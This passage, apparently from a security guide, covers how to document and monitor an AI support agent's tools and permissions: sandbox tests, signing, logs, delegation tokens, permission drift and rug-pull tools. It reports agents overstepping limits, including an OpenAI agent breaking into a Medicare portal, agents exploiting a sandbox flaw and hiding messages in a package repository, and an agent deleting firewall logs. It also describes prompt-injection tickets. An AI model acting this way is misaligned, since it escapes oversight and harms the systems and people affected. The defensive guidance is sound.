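A program can check the declared levels against the inferred ones quite reliably. The weak point is the claim that the inferred levels are high enough. SkillFortify infers them by matching patterns. For example, a web address implies at least "read" access to the network. If a skill contacts a server in a way that matches no pattern, the inferred level will be too low and the conclusion won't follow. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the catalogue of behaviours is necessarily partial and that SkillFortify misses some attacks.

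His 540-skill benchmark gives an idea of how many. SkillFortify raised no false alarms on the 270 harmless skills and had an F1 score of 96.15%. F1 combines precision, here 100%, with recall $R$, the share of malicious skills found:

$$\frac{2R}{1+R} = 0.9615, \quad \text{so} \quad R \approx 0.926.$$

The program therefore missed about 20 of the 270 malicious skills. These misses don't contradict the theorem, which covers only the behaviour that the program models. Even with a complete catalogue, a harmful skill could pass. For example, a skill that declares that it reads files and sends data over the network can upload a private file without exceeding its declaration. The program also has no declaration to check if the author doesn't provide one.

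Two other proofs in the paper depend on the environment where the skill runs. Bhardwaj proves that an attacker who can alter skills on their way to the user and tamper with registries can reproduce the effects of any other attacker in the same class of models. This proof assumes a perfect sandbox, in which a skill can't reach a resource without a capability for it. He also proves that skills can't gain authority beyond what their declared capabilities lead to, provided the environment enforces capabilities strictly. His survey found no such formal capability model in OpenClaw, Anthropic's skills or MCP. Real sandboxes can also have flaws, like the one OpenAI's agents exploited in July 2026.

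### Running the tool in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment where a reviewer can run a tool and record the files it opens, the programs it starts and its network connections. If the "local" PDF converter tried to upload a file, the record should show the attempt. This record doesn't depend on the tool's description or on how the reviewer reads its code.

However, one run covers only a small part of what a tool can do. Pandey and colleagues ran all but three of their 6,309 skills with an agent in a sandbox. Half the skills appeared able to run shell commands, but only 518, or about 8%, were recorded doing so. One group of skills included a setup script that would have made lasting changes to the agent's configuration, but the agent never ran it because none of the skills' other files mentioned it.

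Reading the code and running it in a sandbox also revealed different risks. Of the 3,339 skills that at least one method flagged as risky, both flagged 978, reading alone flagged 1,653 and the sandbox alone flagged 708. A company that used only one method would have missed many of these warnings, although some may have been false alarms.

It can also be hard to tell whether the skill or the agent caused an action. In a smaller group of tests, the researchers also ran the agent without the skill, and it used the shell and read environment settings every time. A reviewer should therefore do a run without the tool for comparison and several with it, using different tasks. Even many clean runs can't prove that a tool will never make an unwanted connection.

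### Signatures and independent review

A digital signature lets a company check that a package came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. The check would fail if a registry had replaced the package, unless whoever replaced it also had the key. The signature doesn't show what the package does, and a malicious author can sign malicious code.

A signature on a skill may also not cover everything the skill uses. Pandey and colleagues found 2,871 skills that depended on other software, and 99% of them didn't specify an exact version for at least one component. The author's signature would stay valid even if that component changed. They suggest that an independent assessor could examine a skill, write a profile of its capabilities and sign the profile for that exact version of the skill, but they haven't built or tested such a system.

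A badge on a listing is not enough independent review. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of 65,175 ClawHub skills had no stars and no comments, so there was little sign that other users had examined them. Three scanners disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked.

To check the scanners, two people with security experience labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. They decided that 69 needed a closer look. After weighting, the scanners found between 21.67% and 61.06% of the skills that the human reviewers would have flagged. These rates apply to a pool of 276 skills with exactly matching archived files, not to the whole registry. The reviewers also flagged privacy and financial concerns that a malware scanner may not look for.

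People who read every file can do better, but they need time. Pandey and colleagues had reviewers read 140 skills that their scanner had classified as benign, and the reviewers found no missed threats. This supports the scanner's classifications of malice in that sample, but it doesn't show that those skills had only the access they needed.

The company has no code to read for the scheduler, and a sandbox would record only what the harness sends and receives. The company could ask the vendor for an independent assessment that covers token B, which can read the staff mailbox. It could also connect the scheduler to a test account, put a message with a unique phrase in the test mailbox, and ask the agent to book several appointments. If the phrase appeared in a reply, the company would know that mailbox text can reach the model. The token would still have permission to read the mailbox even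 if the phrase never appeared.

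## How are an agent's links and permissions monitored in operation?

A test only shows what a tool did during the test, so once the agent is working for real customers, the company has to rely on logs, the records that software writes as it runs. No single log covers everything an agent does, because the model, its tools and the systems behind them run in different places and often belong to different organisations. The company therefore has to collect several logs, match the entries for each task, and compare what happened with what it meant to allow.

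### Where the evidence is

Take the attack in which a stranger's ticket makes the support agent email out another customer's record. Five kinds of log could contain evidence of the theft:

| Log source | What it would show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own trace, written by the harness | The ticket text, the lookup and the email, in order | Anything a tool does after it receives a call |
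| A gateway between the agent and its tools | Each call and its arguments, and whether a rule allowed it | Calls that bypass the gateway, and usually the text that prompted a call |
| The identity provider, which checks logins and issues tokens | When the service account got a token, and the token's scope | What the account did with the token |
| The systems acted on | The customer record that the account read, and the email that went out | The ticket behind the request |
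| Network traffic | Which servers exchanged data, when and how much | The contents of encrypted connections, and events inside the vendor's servers |

The trace is the easiest of these to follow. OpenAI notes that harness records can often help explain the purpose of an action and which credentials the agent used. But the model writes part of that explanation and may give a wrong reason. An agent that can edit its own logs could also remove the evidence, like the update agent that deleted firewall logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise operators to run agents in environments without write access to logs, and to use several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs.

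A gateway also records the calls it refuses, which never reach the target system. However, an agent that can run shell commands and has an open internet connection may contact a service directly, and the gateway does not record those calls.

The identity provider's log helps spot a token with an unexpected scope. It doesn't record every use of a token, though, because many services check tokens themselves. It also omits keys the provider didn't issue, such as the API key the harness uses for the scheduler.

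The logs of the systems an agent acts on usually provide the best evidence of what happened, but some systems log only changes, not reads. The company can check by reading a test record and looking for that read in the log. According to the scheduler's entry, the vendor withholds its log of mailbox reads, but the company's own email service may have recorded them because the mailbox belongs to the company. Those records would identify the vendor, but not the agent or the ticket.

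Monitoring network traffic can reveal undocumented connections, but it is less useful when the agent is supposed to contact the destination. In July 2026, OpenAI agents exchanged messages through a package repository that they also used to install software, so a list of their connections might have looked normal.

### Agent traces in OpenTelemetry

To combine these logs, an investigator needs an identifier that appears in all of them. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines a common format for this kind of data, in which a trace is a tree of "spans", each recording one operation with its start and end times. A support ticket would produce one span for the agent's whole run, and below it a span for each model call and tool call. All these spans share a trace ID, and each span below the top one also has the ID of the span above it. When one service calls another over the web, it can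 send the trace ID in a standard header called "traceparent" so that the receiving service can add its own spans to the tree.

The project's conventions for generative AI give standard names to details such as the agent, the conversation, the tool and the tool call. During 2025 the project still marked these conventions as in development, so names could change between versions. Companies using them should record which version their software follows and retest their alerts after an upgrade, because an alert that searches for an old field name will not go off.

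The agent fields mostly describe operations, so a company has to add details of authority itself. OpenAI's minimum list for logging is a reasonable guide to what to add:

- the person or system that started the work, the agent's identity and the task
- the relevant context and policy, with sensitive content minimised or redacted
- the tool's action and its destination
- any approvals and enforcement decisions
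- the result and its material effect
- a link to the company's other security logs

Engineers developed tracing largely to find slow or faulty software. A sample of traces is often enough for that, but not for security. If the company kept a random 10% of its traces, it would have a 90% chance of discarding the trace of a single malicious ticket. It could instead keep every trace in which the agent used the customer lookup, the email sender or the scheduler.

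### Carrying identity through delegation

A trace ID is only a number that any program can copy. It helps an investigator find related entries but doesn't prove who authorised the work. To prove that, the credential itself has to identify the parties.

OpenAI describes a system that creates a task token when a user or another system makes a request to an agent. The token is bound to both the requester and the agent's runtime. The harness can then exchange it for narrower, short-lived credentials, each covering a specific resource and action. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, has fields for recording whom an agent acts for. The token names a subject, whose authority the request relies on, and an actor, which makes the request. If the actor delegates the work, the next token can also list the earlier actors.

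For the support agent, the process might look like this:

1. The ticket system opens task 4817. The company's token service issues a token that names the support team as the subject, the agent as the actor and 4817 as the task.
2. The harness exchanges this for a token that allows one read of the customer records and expires after five minutes.
3. The customer database checks the token and logs the task number with the record it returns.
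4. The harness gets another token for the email sender, and the email service logs the task number with the recipient.

An investigator who finds a suspicious email could then search for 4817 and see the ticket, the lookup and the message together. With the existing service account, the database log would show only that account, so the investigator would have to match entries by time, and would be guessing if the agent had handled 20 tickets in that minute.

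The subject in this example is the support team, although a customer's ticket started the task. The customer has no authority over the customer records and so can't delegate any. If a log named the customer as the subject, a reader could wrongly conclude that the customer had the right to request the lookup. The case is simpler when an employee asks an internal assistant for help, because the employee both starts the task and supplies the authority.

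The chain can break at several points. The scheduler's vendor reads the staff mailbox with its own token, so the mailbox log will lack the task number unless the vendor passes it on. The six agencies say operators can't always see the additional links created when an agent starts sub-agents. They recommend that agents not delegate without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

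Memory can also break the chain, because text the agent saved while working on ticket 4817 may affect its answer to ticket 5200. The harness can keep the link by storing the original task number with each saved item.

### Comparing declared, granted and used permissions

With the logs in order, the company can check them against its record. Let $D$, $G$ and $U$ be the sets of declared, granted and used permissions. Suppose the company finds 12 declared permissions, 19 granted and 8 used. Of the 19 grants, 11 are declared. Of the 8 permissions used, 7 are declared, and all 8 are granted. The differences are then

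$$|G \setminus D| = 19 - 11 = 8, \qquad |D \setminus G| = 12 - 11 = 1,$$

$$|U \setminus D| = 8 - 7 = 1, \qquad |G \setminus U| = 19 - 8 = 11.$$

Here $G \setminus D$ means everything in $G$ that isn't in $D$. Each difference needs a different response:

| Difference | Count | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Undocumented grants, $G \setminus D$ | 8 | Find out who granted each one and why, then remove it or approve and document it |
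| Stale entry, $D \setminus G$ | 1 | Confirm that the grant no longer exists, then correct the record |
| Undocumented use, $U \setminus D$ | 1 | Investigate at once, starting with the task behind it |
| Unused grants, $G \setminus U$ | 11 | Remove each one unless the owner can show a need for it |

The rows list 21 findings but cover only 13 permissions, because some permissions appear in two rows. Seven permissions are granted but neither declared nor used, and these are the best candidates for removal. Four are declared and granted but unused. The other two are the undocumented use and the stale entry.

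The undocumented use comes first because the access has already been used. Suppose the logs show the ticket reader's account closing tickets, which the record doesn't mention. The cause may be legitimate, such as a new feature that nobody documented, or it may be a customer's text. Adding "close tickets" to the record would make the sets agree without explaining why the tickets were closed. If the use looks malicious, the company should both stop the agent and revoke the credential. OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave a token valid elsewhere, while revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

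The stale entry might be for an old ticket archive that the company has closed. The entry gives the agent no access, but it can mislead a reviewer, and a setup program that reads the record might grant the permission again. It could also mean that the list of grants is incomplete, so the company should check the archive itself before deleting the entry.

In this example, the agent used nothing outside its listed grants. If such a use did appear in the logs, the most likely explanation would be that the company had missed a credential or an inherited role when it listed the grants. Access control could also have failed, which would be more serious.

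An unused grant isn't always safe to remove. The agent may need it for a rare task, such as canceling appointments in bulk when an office closes unexpectedly, and a month of logs would probably not include such a closure. Another program may share the service account and depend on a permission that the agent never uses. The vendor may also sell access in bundles. If the smallest scope that lets the scheduler change calendars also lets it read a mailbox, the company can't remove one permission without the other.

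The company can sometimes keep an ability without giving the agent standing permission to use it. The six agencies recommend just-in-time credentials for high-impact or privileged actions, so the agent could receive permission to cancel appointments in bulk only when someone needs it. The owner could switch off the other unused grants one at a time in a test system, running the agent's usual tasks after each change, and then repeat this in the live system with a quick way to restore access.

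The counts also depend on how the company defines a permission. The record might declare "read customer records", and the service account might have a role with the same name. A program that compares names would find a match, even if the record's author meant one customer's data and the role covers all 50,000. Each permission therefore needs to specify at least an identity, an operation, a resource and any limits. "Read the ticket author's record" and "read any record" are then different permissions, and the wider one appears among the undocumented grants.

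The same method works for whole agents. The six agencies advise organisations to keep a trusted registry of agents and periodically compare it with the agents that are running. A running agent that isn't in the registry may have permissions that nobody has reviewed.

### What the logs can miss or disguise

A log-based comparison misses any activity that wasn't logged, which is the problem with the unmonitored tools that the six agencies warn about. If the company's email service doesn't log reads, the scheduler could read the staff mailbox every day and the permission would still appear unused. So at most 11 grants are unused, and at least one use is undocumented. The company should mark permissions whose use it can't observe as "unknown". Otherwise, it might remove one that a customer's booking depends on or ignore one that somebody is abusing.

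Collecting more logs does not necessarily improve oversight. Agents produce long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context, and the six agencies say much of this can be repetitive, loosely structured or of little use. Agents can also act faster than people can monitor them. The agencies suggest storage-efficient logging and automated detection of unusual behaviour, combined with human review.

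When attacks are rare, most of an automated detector's alarms can be false. In an invented example, the support agent handles 7,000 tickets a week, one of them malicious, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but also flags 2% of harmless tickets. It would raise about 140 false alarms a week and an average of 0.9 correct ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be real. Neither the six agencies nor OpenAI gives detection rates for the monitoring they recommend, so a company would have to measure its own detector's rate by planting test attacks and counting how many are caught.

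Some harmful actions also look legitimate in the logs. In the agencies' procurement scenario, the attacker's payments go through under a trusted agent's identity. The agencies say detection software usually learns normal behaviour, so it may miss an impostor until a confirmed anomaly appears. Good identity records don't solve this. If a malicious ticket makes the support agent email another customer's record, every log entry will still correctly name the support team, the agent and task 4817.

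A better check compares the agent's action with its task. The company could raise an alarm whenever the agent looks up anyone other than the ticket's author, or emails a customer's record to an address that isn't in that record. These rules need only a few fields and should produce fewer false alarms than a general search for unusual behaviour. They would still miss some attacks, such as a request to put the author's own details into a note for the scheduler. They would also flag some legitimate tickets, for instance one from a daughter writing on her father's behalf.

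### Access to an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI took almost two months to notice. The agent was working on an internal test that required it to find information about public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November to reconstruct what followed.

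The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the agency Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI later told the agency that the model had found a way to run commands on the server through its public reporting interface, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

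| Date in eastern Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in universal time) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 88 |

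The delay had several causes. OpenAI found the access only during a retrospective review of billions of agent training and evaluation runs. It took four more weeks to send its email, a gap it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. The email went to an address for tips from the public, where Services Australia's staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check.

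Services Australia had not itself reported the access. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. An identity provider would not have helped, because the agent never logged in. The agency's logs were still useful afterwards, and on 18 September its staff were using them to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI described.

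Searching old runs is also expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated processors. The search covers tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. A support agent would produce far less data, but a smaller company also has fewer people to search it.

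Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors in-training models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it isn't supposed to. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed the company to alert the government of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours. That is much faster than the earlier 83 days, but the comparison rests on one case and OpenAI's own account. Part of the improvement must come from a change in policy, since Kwon said the company would now notify those affected before it fully understood an incident.

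Monitoring also depends on people acting on alerts, but OpenAI's staff had let the Hugging Face evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June.

Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar access to Australian government sites. This finding is reassuring only to the extent that the search could detect such access.

On 10 November, the government announced that it had accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it ordered after the incident, but it had not yet released the full report, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The public account of what the agent did therefore still depends heavily on OpenAI's description and the tabled correspondence.

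### The privacy cost of logging

A complete trace of the support agent would include every ticket it read and every customer record it looked up. Over time, the trace store could become a second copy of much of the customer database, possibly with weaker access controls. OpenAI warns that logging prompts and context can create privacy obligations. It recommends keeping the references and decisions needed to review an action, but as little of the content as possible. OpenTelemetry's conventions similarly make recording prompts, tool arguments and tool results optional.

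The company could log the ticket number, the customer's ID, the tool and the decision, but not the ticket's text. An investigator could still find a malicious instruction in the ticket system, unless someone had deleted the ticket. But the company may have no other copy of the scheduler's replies. If the harness doesn't save them, nobody will be able to tell whether an instruction in a reply caused the agent's next action. The company could save those replies in a separate store that only investigators can open, and log each time someone opens it.

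Replacing an email address with a hash gives less protection than it seems to, because anyone with the customer list can hash all 50,000 addresses and look for a match. A keyed hash, which also uses a secret value, prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

Using a language model to search the logs adds another risk. The attacker's ticket is in those logs, so its instructions will reach the second model too. That model should have read-only access and no way to send data outside the company.

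The hardest choice is how long to keep the logs. A 30-day limit would put less personal data at risk, but in the Medicare case it would have deleted the evidence more than three weeks before OpenAI documented the access. With a 90-day limit, Services Australia's staff would have read the email six days before the evidence was deleted. The company could keep task numbers, tool names and destinations for a year and delete the text after 90 days, as long as the harness already keeps the scheduler's replies.

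## How is the record kept true as the system changes?

The support agent's record describes the scheduler as the company found it on 5 October 2026. If an administrator expands the permissions of the vendor's token a week later, the entry becomes wrong even though nobody has edited it. This is an example of authority drift, which is change over time in what an agent can do relative to what somebody reviewed and approved. A company can catch much of this drift by comparing versions of the record before each release, but it needs other methods to catch changes that a vendor makes on its own servers.

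### Where authority drift comes from

Dutta and Moharir point out that an agent's authority can drift while its model, application code and software components all stay the same. It also depends on prompts, credentials, memory settings and approval rules, which different people change for different reasons. The support agent could drift in at least eight ways:

| Source of drift | Example | Who makes the change |
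|---|---|---|
| New tool | An engineer adds a refund tool | The company |
| Wider scope | An administrator lets the vendor's token read more files | The company, often at the vendor's request |
| Altered prompt | A new instruction tells the agent to handle billing disputes | The company |
| Altered descriptor | The scheduler starts to accept file attachments | The vendor |
| Persistent memory | Text from one ticket stays available for the next | The company |
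| Removed approval step | Staff no longer check refunds | The company |
| New model version | A new model runs under the old name | The model's provider |
| New sub-agent | The agent creates a helper to translate a ticket | The agent, during the task |

The company can require a review before it makes its own changes, but it may learn of a provider's changes only by checking for them.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, describe a harder case, in which no component changes. When a coding agent moves from testing code to publishing it, its actions have larger consequences even though its model, tools and credentials are the same. Zhang and Zhang therefore treat the phase of the work as part of what the user authorised. Their paper is formal and doesn't measure how often this happens.

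A grant can also remain in place after its purpose has ended. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found that in 44 of 695 cases, permissions or decisions that users had delegated for one purpose gradually extended into broader activities. Comparing two versions of the record wouldn't reveal an outdated grant, because the entry would be the same in both.

Authority drift concerns what an agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the similar term "authorization drift" differently, for an agent that is trying to do a good job but exceeds its limits through a series of steps that each seem reasonable.

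### Changes on the provider's side

The public MCP registry is a catalogue where anyone can publish a server under a name. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers listed there in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their published description, software packages or web address. In 40.6%, at least one change was "silent", meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. Many of these changes may be trivial, since about nine in ten servers with a silent change had rewritten their description, perhaps only to correct a typo.

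The 370 servers that moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a connected client could distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) reports less change, with 75.2% of servers unchanged over 89 days of snapshots. The two results are closer than they look, because Kraishan's 51.1% falls to 21% as a share of all servers, including those with a single version. The registry also grew from 3,510 to 18,966 active servers during the 89 days, so the study covered many of them only briefly.

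Neither study could track tool descriptors, because the registry doesn't store them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) looked at the tools themselves and found that providers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools by the latest version and withdrawn another 22.1%.

Users may not learn that a tool they approved has changed. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, surveyed eight MCP clients and scanners and could determine the behaviour of six. None of the six prompted users for new approval when an approved tool began to accept more kinds of input. The code editor VS Code, for example, ties approval to the tool's name, so the approval still applies after the change.

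### Comparing versions before release

A company can manage the record much as engineers manage code:

1. Keep the record under version control, so that every edit has an author, a date and a reason.
2. Have a script fill in as many fields as it can from the live configuration, as for the access graph. People still have to write down each tool's purpose and owner.
3. Hash each descriptor and prompt.
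4. Before each release, have a program compare the new record with the last approved one and list the differences.
5. If authority has grown, hold the release until someone other than the person who made the change has reviewed it.
6. Run the script daily as well, because an administrator can widen a grant without releasing any software.

Let $A$ be the set of permissions in the approved record and $N$ the set in the new one. The release needs a review if

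$$N \setminus A \neq \varnothing,$$

that is, if the new record contains any permission that the approved one doesn't. It should also need one if somebody has removed an approval step or switched off a log. Those changes add no permission, but they weaken the controls that made the existing permissions acceptable.

A series of small increases can each look minor to a reviewer. Zhang and Zhang address this with a ceiling, $B$, which the user fixes when granting access. If the system proposes authority $P^{\text{prop}}_t$ at time $t$, the agent receives only

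$$P_t = P^{\text{prop}}_t \cap B.$$

An agent's authority can rise and fall within the limit its user has granted, but only a new grant from the user can raise that limit. A good record of completed tasks can't raise it, because the agent helps produce that record. This fits the advice of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners to widen an agent's access in phases, as long as a person sets the final limit in advance.

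*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes repeating the comparison while the agent runs. The agent's certificate contains a single hash of all its tools. If the current tools give a different hash, the agent loses access until a person reauthorises it. Zhou, who works for a company, reports that a basic check takes about 97 microseconds, so speed shouldn't be an obstacle. Interruptions could be a problem, though, because even correcting a typo in a tool's descriptor would change the hash and cut off the agent's access.

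### The test with 33 changes

Dutta and Moharir tested AgentRiskBOM's comparison program on the records of their 13 agents. They applied up to three randomly selected changes to each record, such as adding a tool, raising the agent's autonomy, removing an approval step or disabling a log. The program found all 33 changes and identified the type of each correctly.

The researchers edited the records, not the agents, so every change was already in the file that the program read. The test shows that the program can compare two files correctly. If the scheduler's token gained access to a second mailbox and nobody updated the record, the old and new files would match and the program would report nothing. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that their method depends on accurate declarations. All 33 edits also affected authority, so the test doesn't show how many alarms the program would raise over harmless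 edits.

Generating the permission scopes from the identity system helps keep the record accurate, because the record then updates automatically when someone grants wider access. It doesn't help with facts that only the vendor has.

### Deciding whether authority has grown

Some changes clearly add authority, but it can be harder to tell whether an update to a tool's input format does. Ameur and colleagues give an example from Desktop Commander, an MCP server that runs commands on a computer. Version 0.1.34 accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so the update was backward compatible. But a company that had written rules about which commands were safe in one shell could no longer rely on them.

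Let $[S]$ be the set of calls that the old format accepts and $[S']$ the set that the new format accepts. The update is backward compatible if

$$[S] \subseteq [S'].$$

Let $K$ be the arguments that affect authority, for instance by deciding where data goes, and let $\pi_K$ pick out the values those arguments can take. Authority doesn't grow if

$$\pi_K[S'] \subseteq \pi_K[S].$$

An update that accepts more values than before can still be compatible, but it adds authority if any of the new values matters.

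Ameur and colleagues applied several approval rules to 604 releases of 39 public server packages from January 2025 to September 2026. Of 580 compatible changes to input formats, 412 allowed new inputs. Many of these additions, such as allowing a longer page of results, would be harmless. Human reviewers confirmed at least 76 changes that added or widened an argument affecting authority.

| Rule for asking again | Questions about existing tools | Compatible widenings accepted silently |
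|---|---|---|
| Any change to the descriptor | 2,004 | 0 |
| Any change to the input format | 1,197 | 0 |
| The input format may allow something new (SchemaCaps) | 645 | 0 |
| Old calls may no longer work | 617 | 412 |

The zero for SchemaCaps follows from how the researchers built the rule, although they also tested it for errors. The sample also isn't representative. A program that looked for suspicious argument names flagged 84 of the compatible changes, and 62 of those came from two packages.

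SchemaCaps reduces the number of approval questions partly by ignoring changes to tool descriptions. This is a weakness for outside tools, because the model reads the description and an attacker could put an instruction in it. Asking about every change produced an average of 51 questions per package over 21 months, or two to three a month. A company with one outside tool could probably manage that, but at a company with hundreds, staff would soon be approving changes without reading them.

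### Tools altered after approval

In a "rug pull", a provider maliciously alters a tool after the user has approved it. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a "Daily Wallpaper" tool that later starts searching the user's documents for financial terms and uploading the matching files. The tool keeps its name and version number, so nothing prompts the user to approve it again. *MCPXKIT* (2025) credits Invariant Labs, a security company, with proposing the attack.

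Researchers have shown that rug pulls work, but there is little evidence of how often they happen. Kraishan searched the code of 14,353 servers for hidden instructions in tool descriptors and found none. The search would miss disguised instructions, and because it covered only one point in time, it would also miss any instructions a provider added later.

*ETDI* proposes signed, versioned descriptors. As Ameur and colleagues summarise it, the client asks the user to approve each new version. But a malicious provider can still sign a harmful version, just as with signed packages, and hope the user approves it.

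Neither a hash of the descriptor nor a signature on it covers the vendor's code. The scheduler's vendor could start copying every booking note to an advertising company, and both checks would still pass. Ameur and colleagues staged an attack of this kind with a scripted agent, and it got past every rule they compared, including the rule to ask about any change.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, also lists attacks in which the provider redirects the tool to another server or a harmful update reaches one of its software components, and both kinds of attack can leave the descriptor unchanged.

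For a tool it installs itself, the company can keep the record accurate by hashing the code and fixing the version of every component. Zhou hashes the source code of open-source tools but only the public descriptor of closed ones, so the check is weaker for closed tools, whose code the company can't inspect. Zhang and Zhang note that even unchanged local code may pass requests to an online service that has changed.

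The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend an allow list of approved tools and versions, but the scheduler's vendor doesn't number its releases. The company could ask for a contract term that requires the vendor to give notice of changes, watch for a new web address and repeat its test with a marked message in a test mailbox. It should also keep the permissions on the vendor's token as narrow as possible, to limit the damage from changes it never detects.

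### The scheduler gains access to a shared drive

Suppose the scheduler's vendor adds a feature that attaches documents to appointments. It asks for permission to read a shared drive of internal files, and an administrator agrees. The daily script finds the wider grant and compares it with the approved record:

| Item | Approved record | New record |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptor hash | 3f9a…c21e | 3f9a…c21e |
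| Scope of the vendor's token | Staff calendars and one mailbox | Staff calendars, one mailbox and the shared drive |
| Untrusted sources | 2 | 2 |
| Sensitive stores | 2 | 3 |
| Outward channels | 2 | 2 |
| Combinations | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 |

The hash is the same because the vendor didn't edit the descriptor. A company that monitored only descriptors, or only the harness, which never handles this token, would miss the change.

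Each of the two sources can now combine with the drive and either of the two channels, which adds four combinations. Two of them send the files back to the scheduler, whose vendor can already read them. The other two are more serious because they send the files out by email. For example, a stranger might write a ticket that gets the agent to request a contract through the scheduler and email it to an outside address. An attacker who broke into the vendor's systems could also read the drive without using the agent.

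The reviewer should first ask whether booking an appointment requires these files. If it doesn't, the company can withdraw the permission and return to eight combinations. If customers need some documents, the company could give the vendor access to one folder. The count would stay at 12 if that folder held anything confidential, though an attacker could take far less. It would return to eight if the folder held only public leaflets. The company should also require a review before an administrator grants consent, because the vendor could have copied the whole drive before the script ran.

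### Scheduled and triggered reviews

The scheduler's next planned review is on 5 January 2027, 92 days after the last one. If the company relied on that date alone, a change on a random day would go unreviewed for an average of 46 days. Servers can change much faster than that. Among the multi-version servers in Kraishan's census that changed, half first changed on the day they were published.

A triggered review is faster, but it needs a visible event, such as a new hash or a wider scope. It won't happen if the vendor rewrites its code but keeps the same descriptor, or if the reason for a grant no longer applies. In the procurement example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, other agents gradually came to rely on the purchasing agent, although nobody had given it a new permission.

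The company therefore needs triggered reviews for individual changes and a scheduled review to check whether each tool still needs its access, repeat the vendor tests and compare the record with the logs. It also has to decide what happens while a triggered review is pending. Suspending the scheduler would be safer, but customers couldn't book appointments through the agent until someone finished the review. A reasonable compromise is to suspend a tool automatically if its scope or web address changes, and to give the owner a day or two to check a reworded description.

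### Agents too short-lived to list

Some agents create sub-agents for a single task and delete them seconds later. If the support agent created a translation helper for one ticket in ten, it would create 700 a week, and each helper's entry in the record would be out of date before anyone read it. The six agencies also advise organisations to deny access to any agent missing from a trusted registry. That rule would block every helper unless software registered it automatically.

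The company can instead record a template that covers all helpers of the same type:

| Field | Entry for the translation helper |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Translate one ticket or one reply |
| Data | The text to translate |
| Tools and credentials | None |
| Lifetime | 60 seconds |
| Number | At most two per ticket |
| Further delegation | Not allowed |
| Logs | Task number, parent agent, start and end times |

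A reviewer approves the template once, and any change to it goes through the same review as a new tool. The harness must refuse to create a helper that doesn't fit a template, since the agent could otherwise invent a type of helper that nobody has reviewed.

Other helpers may need tools and credentials, so their templates need limits on what a parent can pass on. Zhang and Zhang describe authority partly by the resources $R$ it covers, the types of effect $E$ it allows and the number of protected actions $\tau$ it permits. If parent and child work under the same grant, the child's authority must satisfy

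$$R_{\text{child}} \subseteq R_{\text{parent}}, \quad E_{\text{child}} \subseteq E_{\text{parent}}, \quad \tau_{\text{child}} \leq \tau_{\text{parent}}.$$

Zhou adds a depth limit that must shrink with each delegation, so that every chain eventually ends. Even with a limit of three levels, one ticket could produce 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 sub-agents if each agent could create five others. The company should therefore also cap the total number of sub-agents for each task. It should make them share one budget of actions too, because five sub-agents with separate budgets of ten could take 50 actions.

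Each template should be a node in the access graph, linked in both directions to the parent. Suppose one helper can read customer records and another can send email. Neither can leak a record alone, but the first can return it to the parent, which can pass it to the second.

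## What must developers and deployers document, and who should see it?

The scheduler's vendor knows what its code does with a booking note, and the company knows which calendars and mailbox it connected, so neither can complete the support agent's record alone. EU law will require some of this information to be shared for some agents, but most official guidance written for agents is still advice.

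### What each side knows

A developer knows a tool's code, its default scopes and how long it keeps data, while a deployer knows which credentials it issued, what data it connected and which actions need approval. The vendor is the scheduler's developer and the company is its deployer. The company is both developer and deployer of its three in-house tools, but the engineer who wrote the customer lookup may never have seen the role that an administrator gave its service account.

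| Who tells whom | Information about the scheduler | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor to company | Every operation, including side effects | The company's access graph lacks edges |
| Vendor to company | Default scopes, and the narrowest ones that still allow bookings | An administrator accepts the mailbox permission because the vendor asked for it |
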